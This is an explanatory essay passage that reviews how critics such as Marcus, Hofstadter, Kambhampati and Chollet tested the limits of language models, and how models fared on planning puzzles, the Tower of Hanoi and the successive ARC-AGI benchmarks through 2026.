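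Gwern repeated both prompts on GPT-3 in 2020 and got correct sums and more sensible advice. Current chatbots give competent advice about bears, but this is weak evidence against Bender and Koller because the web is full of bear-safety leaflets. Their story was about a situation unlike anything the octopus had experienced. Asking about a newly invented device would be a better test, but their own coconut catapult is no longer suitable because people have discussed it online for years. The arithmetic prompt is stronger evidence because there are endless arithmetic problems that nobody has written down.

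### The Marcus and Davis probes

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies commonsense reasoning, examined GPT-3 in "GPT-3, Bloviator", an article in *MIT Technology Review* (Marcus and Davis, 2020).

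One of Marcus and Davis's prompts describes someone at a party who adds sugar to sour lemonade and, having no spoon, stirs it with a cigarette. GPT-3 continued that this was a bad idea because the cigarette "kept falling on the floor", then described the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Another prompt concerns a present for a boy who already has the same toy, and the reader should infer that the boy will want to return it. They took this example from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis and wrote that it "remains outside the scope of AI natural-language technology".

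Lists like this show that a failure exists but give little evidence of how common it is. Marcus and Davis called their experiments haphazard and asked other researchers not to use the prompts as a benchmark. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described a later batch as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", though he said the failures made up most of what he had run. He had left out about ten correct answers to variations on one story. His count also excluded some experiments with Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles on which he was confident GPT-3 would do well.

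In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried Marcus's old prompts, unchanged, on a newer version of GPT-3. He reports in *My Bet* that it no longer made many of the earlier mistakes. He followed each prompt with a new one that tested the same idea, to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. He found no sign that it had.

His precaution was reasonable, because a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), had raised the same suspicion that March. The post quotes the economist Gary Smith's question to GPT-3 about whether he could safely walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and the reply that there was nothing to worry about.

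OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. Many of the prompts came from the Playground, the web page where users tried out the models and where Davis ran his 2022 experiments. A critic's question could therefore have entered the training data even if no one at OpenAI meant to fix that particular failure.

New variants of a published question help to show whether a model has gained an ability or only had the answer in its training data. Suppose a model with the ability gets 90 percent of variants right, and a model that only had the published answer gets 30 percent. One correct answer to a variant then favours the ability by 3 to 1, and four in a row favour it by 81 to 1 if the variants are independent. They are not independent if a tester only replaces trophies with medals. The best variants change the correct answer but keep most of the words,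 because a model that relies on memory will then repeat the old answer.

In early 2023, Marcus wrote in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that newer models were more fluent and that "lots of individual mistakes have been addressed". But they still failed easy word problems, which he blamed on the same lack of world models as in 2019. He added that LeCun was the one who had changed, since LeCun had once accused him of fighting a rearguard battle and was now making the same points himself.

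Marcus may be right about the underlying cause, but no list of mistakes can refute him if every repaired mistake counts as superficial and every new one as proof. He later committed to dated lists of tasks, which are much easier to check.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. GPT-3 answered that the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes and that fried eggs typically have toast and fruit for breakfast. It also gave a date for Egypt's second trip across the Golden Gate Bridge. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He offered this as evidence about existing systems and did not claim that no later model could do better.

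Within days, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* replied that GPT-3 could recognize nonsense if someone asked it to. The prompt (also recorded in Willison 2022, *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*) told the model to answer "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about real events normally. A failure under one prompt therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and in text, a question asking for a record is usually followed by an answer that gives one.

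But the prompt also gave GPT-3 a hint by stating that some of the questions would be nonsense. When another user showed GPT-3 only that it could object to a question, it rejected the one about Egypt but still gave a walking record. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter* found that, with the "yo be real" prompt, the model treated any question it couldn't answer as nonsense.

Davis tried the prompt on new questions with mixed results. GPT-3 said it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and it answered "Yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster. These are the right answers, and nobody is likely to have published them beforehand. But it also said it didn't know whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's license, or whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, which did not reach Europe until centuries after his death.

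A later commenter on the same post reported that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, answered Hofstadter's questions correctly. By mid-2023, Hofstadter's broader views had changed too. He told Game Thinking TV that he had expected machines to take a very long time to rival human thought, and he described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic. He had long held that thinking depends on loops in which a system refers back to itself, so he was surprised that networks that pass information in only one direction could do so much.

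This is the most complete reversal by any of these critics, but he did not base it on a test whose terms he had set. He still criticized some of the models' writing. In *The Atlantic* that July, he gave a detailed critique of an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice, and found it nothing like him.

### Kambhampati's planning tests

In a 2024 position paper whose title begins "LLMs Can't Plan", Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued that autoregressive language models cannot plan, or check their own plans, without outside help. They had been testing this since 2022 with Blocksworld, a standard problem in which a robot hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange stacks into a given order. A program checks every move, so there is no dispute over whether a model passed.

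Mystery Blocksworld is a renamed version of Blocksworld with the same rules. Picking up a block is called "attack", stacking it is called "overcome", and an object that rests on another "craves" it. A system that works from the rules should solve both versions equally well, but one that relies on familiar sentences about blocks should fail the renamed version.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
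|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 35% | below 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | below 5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Up to the summer of 2024, the results supported Kambhampati. Llama scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4 on the ordinary version but barely higher on the renamed one. Leaked test problems alone don't explain these scores, since both versions had been public for some time and the models still failed the renamed one.

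The reasoning model o1-preview, which OpenAI released that September, did much better than earlier models. Kambhampati's group tested it within weeks and called its result a "quantum improvement". Its score fell when the group made the problems harder, to 37 percent with random strings of letters as names and to 24 percent on ordinary Blocksworld problems that need 20 to 40 moves. It recognized only 27 percent of impossible problems and usually wrote out a plan that could not work. A conventional planning program from the 2000s solves all the standard problems, under any names, in a fraction of a second.

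Kambhampati and his colleagues published this result, which contradicted their earlier expectations, but they did not withdraw the claim. They classed o1 as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system whose developers had added reinforcement learning and test-time compute. This is consistent with the original claim, which was about language models by themselves. But a reader who counts reinforcement learning as scaling will consider the claim refuted.

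*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp) tested GPT-5 on Blocksworld and seven other planning domains. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Renaming everything in the problems still lowered its score, but by less than in earlier models. It is therefore no longer fair to say that language models cannot plan, though as of late 2025 they still planned less well when the words were unfamiliar.

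### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. The Tower of Hanoi drew the most attention. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, performed as follows.

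| Disks | Moves required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Nearly always correct |
| 7 | 127 | Correct less than 80% of the time |
| 8 | 255 | Almost never correct |
| 10 | 1,023 | Never correct |

The researchers also found that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the prompt contained a complete procedure for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size.

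In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took this as confirmation that even reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond their training distribution. He credited Kambhampati with perhaps the first demonstration of the problem in a reasoning model.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus and later described as a joke that had got out of hand. It argues that the models ran out of space to print their moves. When asked for a short program to print the solution, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks. The reply also points out that Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution when there are six or more pairs of travellers and the boat holds three, yet Apple scored every answer to those puzzles as a failure.

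The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about space does not hold at the sizes where the models began to fail. A move takes roughly ten tokens to write, so a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. A model that wrote out every move twice would still have had room for 11 disks, but Claude failed at eight.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the failure either. If Claude completed the 127 moves for seven disks correctly 80 percent of the time, the same error rate would let it complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 64 percent of the time. It almost never did, so something else changed. Some models wrote that the list was too long and stopped, which looks more like a choice about what to print than an inability to follow the rules, though a user who wanted the moves still wouldn't get them.

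*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by a group of Spanish researchers, retested both puzzles in July 2025. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that the length of the answer was less of an obstacle. The models still failed at around eight disks, which suggests that the failure Apple reported was at least partly real. On river crossings that have a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, so the failure Apple reported on that puzzle came from the test.

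That November, Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at the technology company Cognizant, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found it. As with Claude Code, a proponent of scaling can attribute the success to test-time compute (the repeated calls), while Marcus can attribute it to the symbolic program that organized them.

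## The ARC benchmark as a declared test, 2019 to 2024

François Chollet, then a Google researcher and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, based his test on a theory of what deep learning lacks, whereas most critics chose their tasks by looking for things that current models got wrong. He published the theory and the test in November 2019, half a year before GPT-3, and kept part of the test secret so that nobody could train on it. He called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its organizers now call this first version ARC-AGI-1.

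### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is intelligent to the extent that it needs little prior knowledge and little practice to become good at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. Without its weighting terms, his formula credits a system that reaches a set level of skill on a task with

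generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and averages this over a range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, but one needs three examples and the other three million, the first is far more intelligent.

For Chollet, skill alone proves little about intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with data. He gives the example of a lookup table that responds to each new situation with whatever worked in the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game while hardly generalizing at all. He saw OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, in much the same way. It beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to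 beat it reliably.

Chollet regards a language model as a very large store of patterns that can also interpolate between them. A bigger model has more skills, but the number of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so a system that relies on stored skills will keep running into tasks it has no skill for. This argument works only if language models do little more than store and interpolate, which is an empirical question. Chollet allowed in 2019 that methods derived from deep learning might turn out to generalize more strongly, but he wanted proof from tests that control for practice, not from another victory over human champions.

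*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet's definition also accounts for knowledge and practice but not computation, which he mentioned only as a possible refinement. This omission became important in 2024. A system that learned a rule from three examples would score well on his main formula even if it used thousands of dollars of electricity.

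### How an ARC task works

Each task has about three demonstration pairs, made up of an input grid and an output grid, followed by a test input. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. Here is a simplified version with one row per grid, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell:

```
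          input          output
pair 1    R . . . B .    . . . R B .
pair 2    R . B . . .    . R B . . .
pair 3    . B . . . R    . B R . . .
```

The first pair also fits the rule "move red three cells to the right". The second pair excludes this rule, since red moves only one cell, but still fits "move red to the right until it hits something". The third pair excludes that too. That leaves the rule that red moves towards blue and stops on contact, which the solver must apply to a test grid where red might be above blue.

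The solver chooses the size of the output grid and fills in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the later competitions allowed two. The tasks require only what he calls core knowledge, such as objects, contact, counting and symmetry, which children have by about age four. They require no language or factual knowledge.

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. Of these, 400 are easy public training tasks that introduce the format and the core knowledge, and 400 are harder public evaluation tasks. By 2024 the organizers had the other 200 in two hidden sets of 100, a "private" set for programs that run offline and a "semi-private" set for commercial models, whose owners could in principle record the questions.

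*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. Chollet has said that average people score about 85 percent, which became the target for the prize. That estimate seems too high for the harder tasks. In a New York University study by LeGris and colleagues, the average participant solved only about 64 percent of the public evaluation tasks, although for 99 percent of the tasks, at least one of ten online workers found the solution.

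### The prize and the claim that progress had stalled

GPT-3 scored zero on the public evaluation tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams and that no deep-learning entry scored above 1 percent. The winner solved 20 percent of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the demonstrations. In 2024 the best score was about 34 percent, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 5 percent of the semi-private tasks.

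On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. Of this, $500,000 (later $600,000) was for the first team to reach 85 percent on the private tasks. ARC Prize (2024) said that "AGI progress has stalled" and that more scale would not enable language models to learn new skills. It called for architectures or algorithms that learn at test time.

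Three months later an update from ARC Prize (2024) described the prize as over a million dollars for proving the "new ideas" hypothesis wrong. The competition couldn't really do that, because entries had to run offline for at most 12 hours on a single P100, an old graphics processor, which excluded the largest models. If nobody won, that would be little evidence about scale, and a win with a new algorithm would confirm the hypothesis. The organizers also ran a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which was a much better test of scaling because it allowed up to $10,000 of calls to commercial models.

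### What Chollet said would change his mind

On the day of the launch, Patel asked Chollet in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* what a model would have to do to convince him that it was on the path to AGI. Chollet wanted to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to something truly novel relative to its training data, but he did not say how many cases that would take.

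Patel asked Chollet whether a model scoring 80 percent on ARC within a year would mean we were on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet answered, provided that nobody had trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He said it would be cheating to write hundreds of thousands of ARC-like tasks by hand, use a program to turn them into hundreds of millions, and train on all of them. Some would resemble the hidden tasks closely enough for the model to retrieve a memorized solution. He accepted a modest amount of ARC-like practice to teach core knowledge, and he considered it legitimate for a language model to write and run code.

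Chollet called brute force over tasks during training cheating. He thought brute force over programs, where a system tries one candidate rule after another while answering, was the right kind of method, but that it would take far too much computation without some way to guess where to look. He expected the solution to be a hybrid in which program search does the reasoning and deep learning suggests the next step.

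This criterion is better than most in the scaling dispute because it has a score and, through Patel's question, a deadline. Its weakness is that outsiders can check the condition about training only if the developer discloses its data.

Patel also said that his more optimistic friends agreed with Chollet that scaled-up language models needed something like "System 2", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. But they expected developers to add it fairly easily within a couple of years, using reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Chollet disagreed, saying that this was "the very hard and unobvious part" and that scaling up the memory was the easy part.

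### Greenblatt's 2,048 programs

Within weeks Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had a strong result with GPT-4o. His system worked as follows.

1. It showed the model a task's demonstrations and asked for a Python program that carries out the rule.
2. It repeated this until it had about 2,048 programs for the task.
3. It ran every program on the demonstration inputs and compared the results with the correct outputs.
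4. It asked the model to debug the most promising failures.
5. It chose programs by how well they reproduced the demonstrations and ran them on the test input.

The system solved 43 percent of the semi-private tasks, compared with 5 percent when GPT-4o wrote the answer directly. Both scores came from the same model, so sampling and checking produced the gain without further pre-training.

Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimated that this approach would need more than 100 million programs per task to win. That works out at a gain of about 2.7 percentage points in accuracy each time the number of programs doubles. Chollet and colleagues estimated that solving 100 tasks would cost millions of dollars.

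Greenblatt's method was close to the hybrid that Chollet had recommended, but it is less clear that the score demonstrated much intelligence. When the organizers pooled the entries from 2020, they found that these brute-force programs had between them solved 49 percent of the private tasks, so methods that involved no learning could solve about half the test. In Greenblatt's favour, those programs used operations that people had written specially for ARC grids, while GPT-4o was a general-purpose model.

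### OpenAI's o3

In September 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 18 percent on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize thought the model's written reasoning "genuinely unlocks greater generalization" but concluded that o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data and would struggle with problems that required new reasoning.

The 2024 competition ended in November with the grand prize unclaimed. In their report, current as of 5 December, Chollet and colleagues called the fact that the benchmark remained unbeaten "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December.

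| System | Method | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct answer | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | Written reasoning | 18% | 21% |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 2,048 programs per task | 43% | 42% |
| o3, lower compute | 6 samples per task | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| o3, higher compute | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | 91.5% |

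ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 used about 172 times as much compute at its higher setting as at its lower one. On the semi-private tasks, o3 produced about 335,000 tokens per task at the lower setting and 57 million at the higher. At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize adopted a year later, this comes to about $26 and $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 for a person.

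These costs are estimates, since o3 had no official price when ARC Prize tested it. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the 400 public tasks at the lower setting, or about $17 each. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the higher setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000.

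o3's higher score passed the 85 percent mark but could not win the grand prize, because o3 was a closed model, used far more compute than the competition allowed, and was tested on a different hidden set. With only 100 tasks, the score has a sampling margin of six or seven points in either direction. The 75.7 percent result fit within the public leaderboard's budget and took first place there.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent (300) of the public training tasks. Chollet's rules allowed this, since he had published those tasks partly to teach core knowledge, and 300 is far fewer than hundreds of millions. But OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders could not tell whether it had also generated variations of the tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without ARC training. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it confirmed that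 this was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested.

In the analysis that accompanied the scores, Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and said that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities. He didn't consider it AGI, because it still failed some tasks that people find very easy. A model that solves a task also may not have acquired a skill it can use again. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models can apply a rule they have inferred to closely related problems.

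### Did o3 confirm Chollet's view or did he rescue it?

Chollet attributed o3's result to search at test time, writing that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He argued that older language models store millions of small programs and fetch whichever one matches the prompt. In his account, o3 combines such programs into a new one by searching through possible chains of written reasoning, presumably with a second model to judge which are promising.

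Chollet's earlier statements give this reading considerable support. In 2019 he described ARC as a problem of program synthesis, in which a system constructs a program from examples, and by 2020 he was recommending deep learning to guide the search for that program. The launch announcement ruled out progress through more scale but explicitly left room for systems that learn at test time. Shortly before o3, Chollet and colleagues predicted that every leading AI system would adopt program synthesis or related test-time search within one to two years. He had therefore distinguished between pre-training and test-time methods before he saw the score.

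The evidence against plain pre-training is also good. Four years of larger models and more data raised the score from zero with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as its largest model yet. It did not reason before answering, and it scored only about 10 percent when ARC Prize tested it.

But parts of his explanation do look like an attempt to rescue his claim. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 worked, and Chollet admitted that "we can only speculate". He inferred the search largely from the model's success. In June he had told Patel that if language models could synthesize new programs, they should be able to do ARC. When o3 did well on it, he concluded that it must be synthesizing new programs. If every success is taken as proof that the system did more than memorize, no ARC score can refute the claim that memorizing is not enough, and the claim needs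 independent evidence about the mechanism.

The verdicts on o1 are also inconsistent. In September ARC Prize placed it within the old paradigm of curve fitting. In December Chollet wrote that language models had long been unable to recombine what they know into new programs, and that "the o series of models fixes that", a series that includes o1. He may have changed his mind because of a much higher score, which would be reasonable, but it would mean the September verdict was wrong.

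OpenAI's o3 was also not quite the hybrid Chollet had in mind. He pointed out that its "programs" were natural-language text, which a computer can't execute and check against the demonstrations the way Greenblatt's system checked Python. Anyone who counts reinforcement learning and test-time compute as scaling could also claim o3 as a success for scale.

Chollet's clearest mistake was overestimating ARC's difficulty. He had been "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year, and Knoop expected ARC to take years. Patel's friends expected developers to add deliberate reasoning fairly easily. If a reader thinks a score like o3's within six months had a 5 percent chance on Chollet's view of the difficulty and a 25 percent chance on the friends' view, the result favours the friends' view by 5 to 1. The result is almost no evidence on whether pre-training alone would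 have been enough, since neither side had predicted that it would.

It is still undecided whether o3 met the condition that Chollet gave Patel. The higher score was above 80 percent and came well within the year, but nobody outside OpenAI could verify whether o3 met the requirement about training data. Chollet had also said only that such a result would "quite possibly" put language models on track for AGI, which is compatible with calling o3 a breakthrough that was not yet AGI.

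ARC-AGI-1 was already losing its value as a test. ARC Prize noted in the same analysis that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81 percent on the private tasks. These entries were programs and small models built for ARC, so a score close to o3's did not require a general-purpose system. For 2025 the organizers moved the grand prize, again with a threshold of 85 percent, to the harder tasks of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

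## Later versions of ARC and the question whether the test moved

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3's result on the first version, and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. AI systems reached high scores on both within twelve months, and the organizers accepted neither result as AGI. A critic could fairly ask whether they would accept any score.

### Harder grids

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids and demonstration pairs. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, the designers tried to exclude tasks that a program could solve by brute-force search. Many of the new tasks combine several rules. A task takes a person about 300 seconds on average, up from about 30 in the first version.

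More than 400 people tried the tasks in person, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. AI Engineer, summarizing a talk by ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, notes that this shows people could solve every task, not that each person could solve all of them.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored zero and reasoning models scored in single digits. It described the series as a test of gaps that "scaling up" does not automatically close. In May 2025 the public version of o3 scored about 3 percent. By December, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task, and a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 percent at $30 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent in February 2026. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol was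 above 90 percent by July.

*ARC-AGI-3* offers training on ARC-like tasks as an explanation for these scores. A developer can have a model invent such tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. When done with millions of tasks, this is much the same as what Chollet called cheating in 2024.

ARC Prize believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it, and gives one piece of evidence. During testing, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This matches ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Gemini's training data evidently included plenty of ARC data, but anyone can download the public tasks, so this is weak evidence that Google trained on millions of artificial ones.

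Entrants to the prize competition, who have far less computing power, have done much worse. A team from NVIDIA won in 2025 with 24 percent, and the grand prize for reaching 85 percent again went unclaimed. For 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 track, ARC Prize guaranteed the grand prize to the best team. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report scoring 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard by combining NVIDIA's model with their own program, which contains no neural network. ARC Prize does not appear to have announced the 2026 winners by early December.

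### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and then work out that the aim is to reproduce a picture in the corner. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

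The designers released 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so that practice on the public set helps less.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they encountered it. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person would score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but a figure well below 100 is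 unsurprising because some testers did not finish.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure comes from the middle of the range among people who completed the level. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 percent for that level. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

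| Result in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| All levels completed, same number of actions as the human baseline | 100% |
| All levels completed, 26% more actions | 63% |
| First three levels completed, same number of actions | 40% |
| All levels completed, twice as many actions | 25% |

A model that finishes the whole game can therefore score lower than one that gets stuck after the third level.

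ARC Prize also changed the scoring shortly after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the March rules, which used the second-best of ten people as the baseline and gave no extra credit for beating that person. The April revision of the paper uses the middle performer as the baseline and gives limited extra credit for beating it. Both changes generally favour the AI, but they made little difference at the time because no leading model scored above 0.5 percent under the new rules.

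### From half a percent to 62.7

These are the scores of successive models on the semi-private games, all without the special settings that OpenAI later asked for.

| Model | When reported (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March–April | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | by May | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

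In May, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they did so badly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models noticed what individual actions did but failed to combine these observations. In the paint game, Opus had worked out rotating and pouring by its sixth step but never realized it had to line up the container first. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout.

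OpenAI gave a different explanation in July. A benchmark tests a model together with its harness, the software that gives it instructions and memory. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarizes old material when the record gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

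For OpenAI's model at least, what looked like an inability to build a picture of the game was therefore partly memory loss. But Sol still scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average person. The experiment also didn't show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2, but OpenAI had used the easier public games, while Opus 5 had played the hidden ones.

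### One model with two scores

ARC Prize had good reasons for a minimal harness. Before the launch, it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few of the public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. Much of the success came from the researchers' strategy, which did not transfer to the other game.

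OpenAI's two settings contain no strategy for ARC. In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly. He acknowledged that allowing such settings makes it harder to compare models from different companies.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize therefore published two sets of results. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

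| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra's score of 62.7 percent measures how well it learns a new game when its only memory of its own thinking is what it writes down. This is the number to compare with other models' scores on the same harness. A model could get this score by finishing every game a little inefficiently, so it doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7 percent of the games.

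The 99.9 percent measures how well Astra learns a new game with the memory that OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with this memory and no extended reasoning, Astra beat its own best standard score by 34 points. TNW also admits that its launch coverage, like many other reports, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

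The higher number seems more relevant to whether a machine can do what people do here. The human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and a person who forgot it each time would probably do badly too. ARC Prize defends the lower number by arguing that a future AGI should be able to cope with the minimal interface.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era". The model does saturate the benchmark on the Provider Adapter harness, where its score is close to the maximum, but not on the Standard harness. Brockman's remark goes well beyond either result. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and are much simpler than the real world.

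ARC Prize conceded that one of its predictions was wrong. Before the launch, it had expected that even when AI could solve the games, it would need many more actions than people do. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. But Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for a success. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can", and whether Astra meets the efficiency part of this for these games depends on whether one counts actions or dollars.

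It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained Astra on artificial games resembling ARC Prize's own. ARC Prize had warned that developers could train on large numbers of such games, but it did not discuss this possibility in its analysis of Astra.

### A planned series or a moving target?

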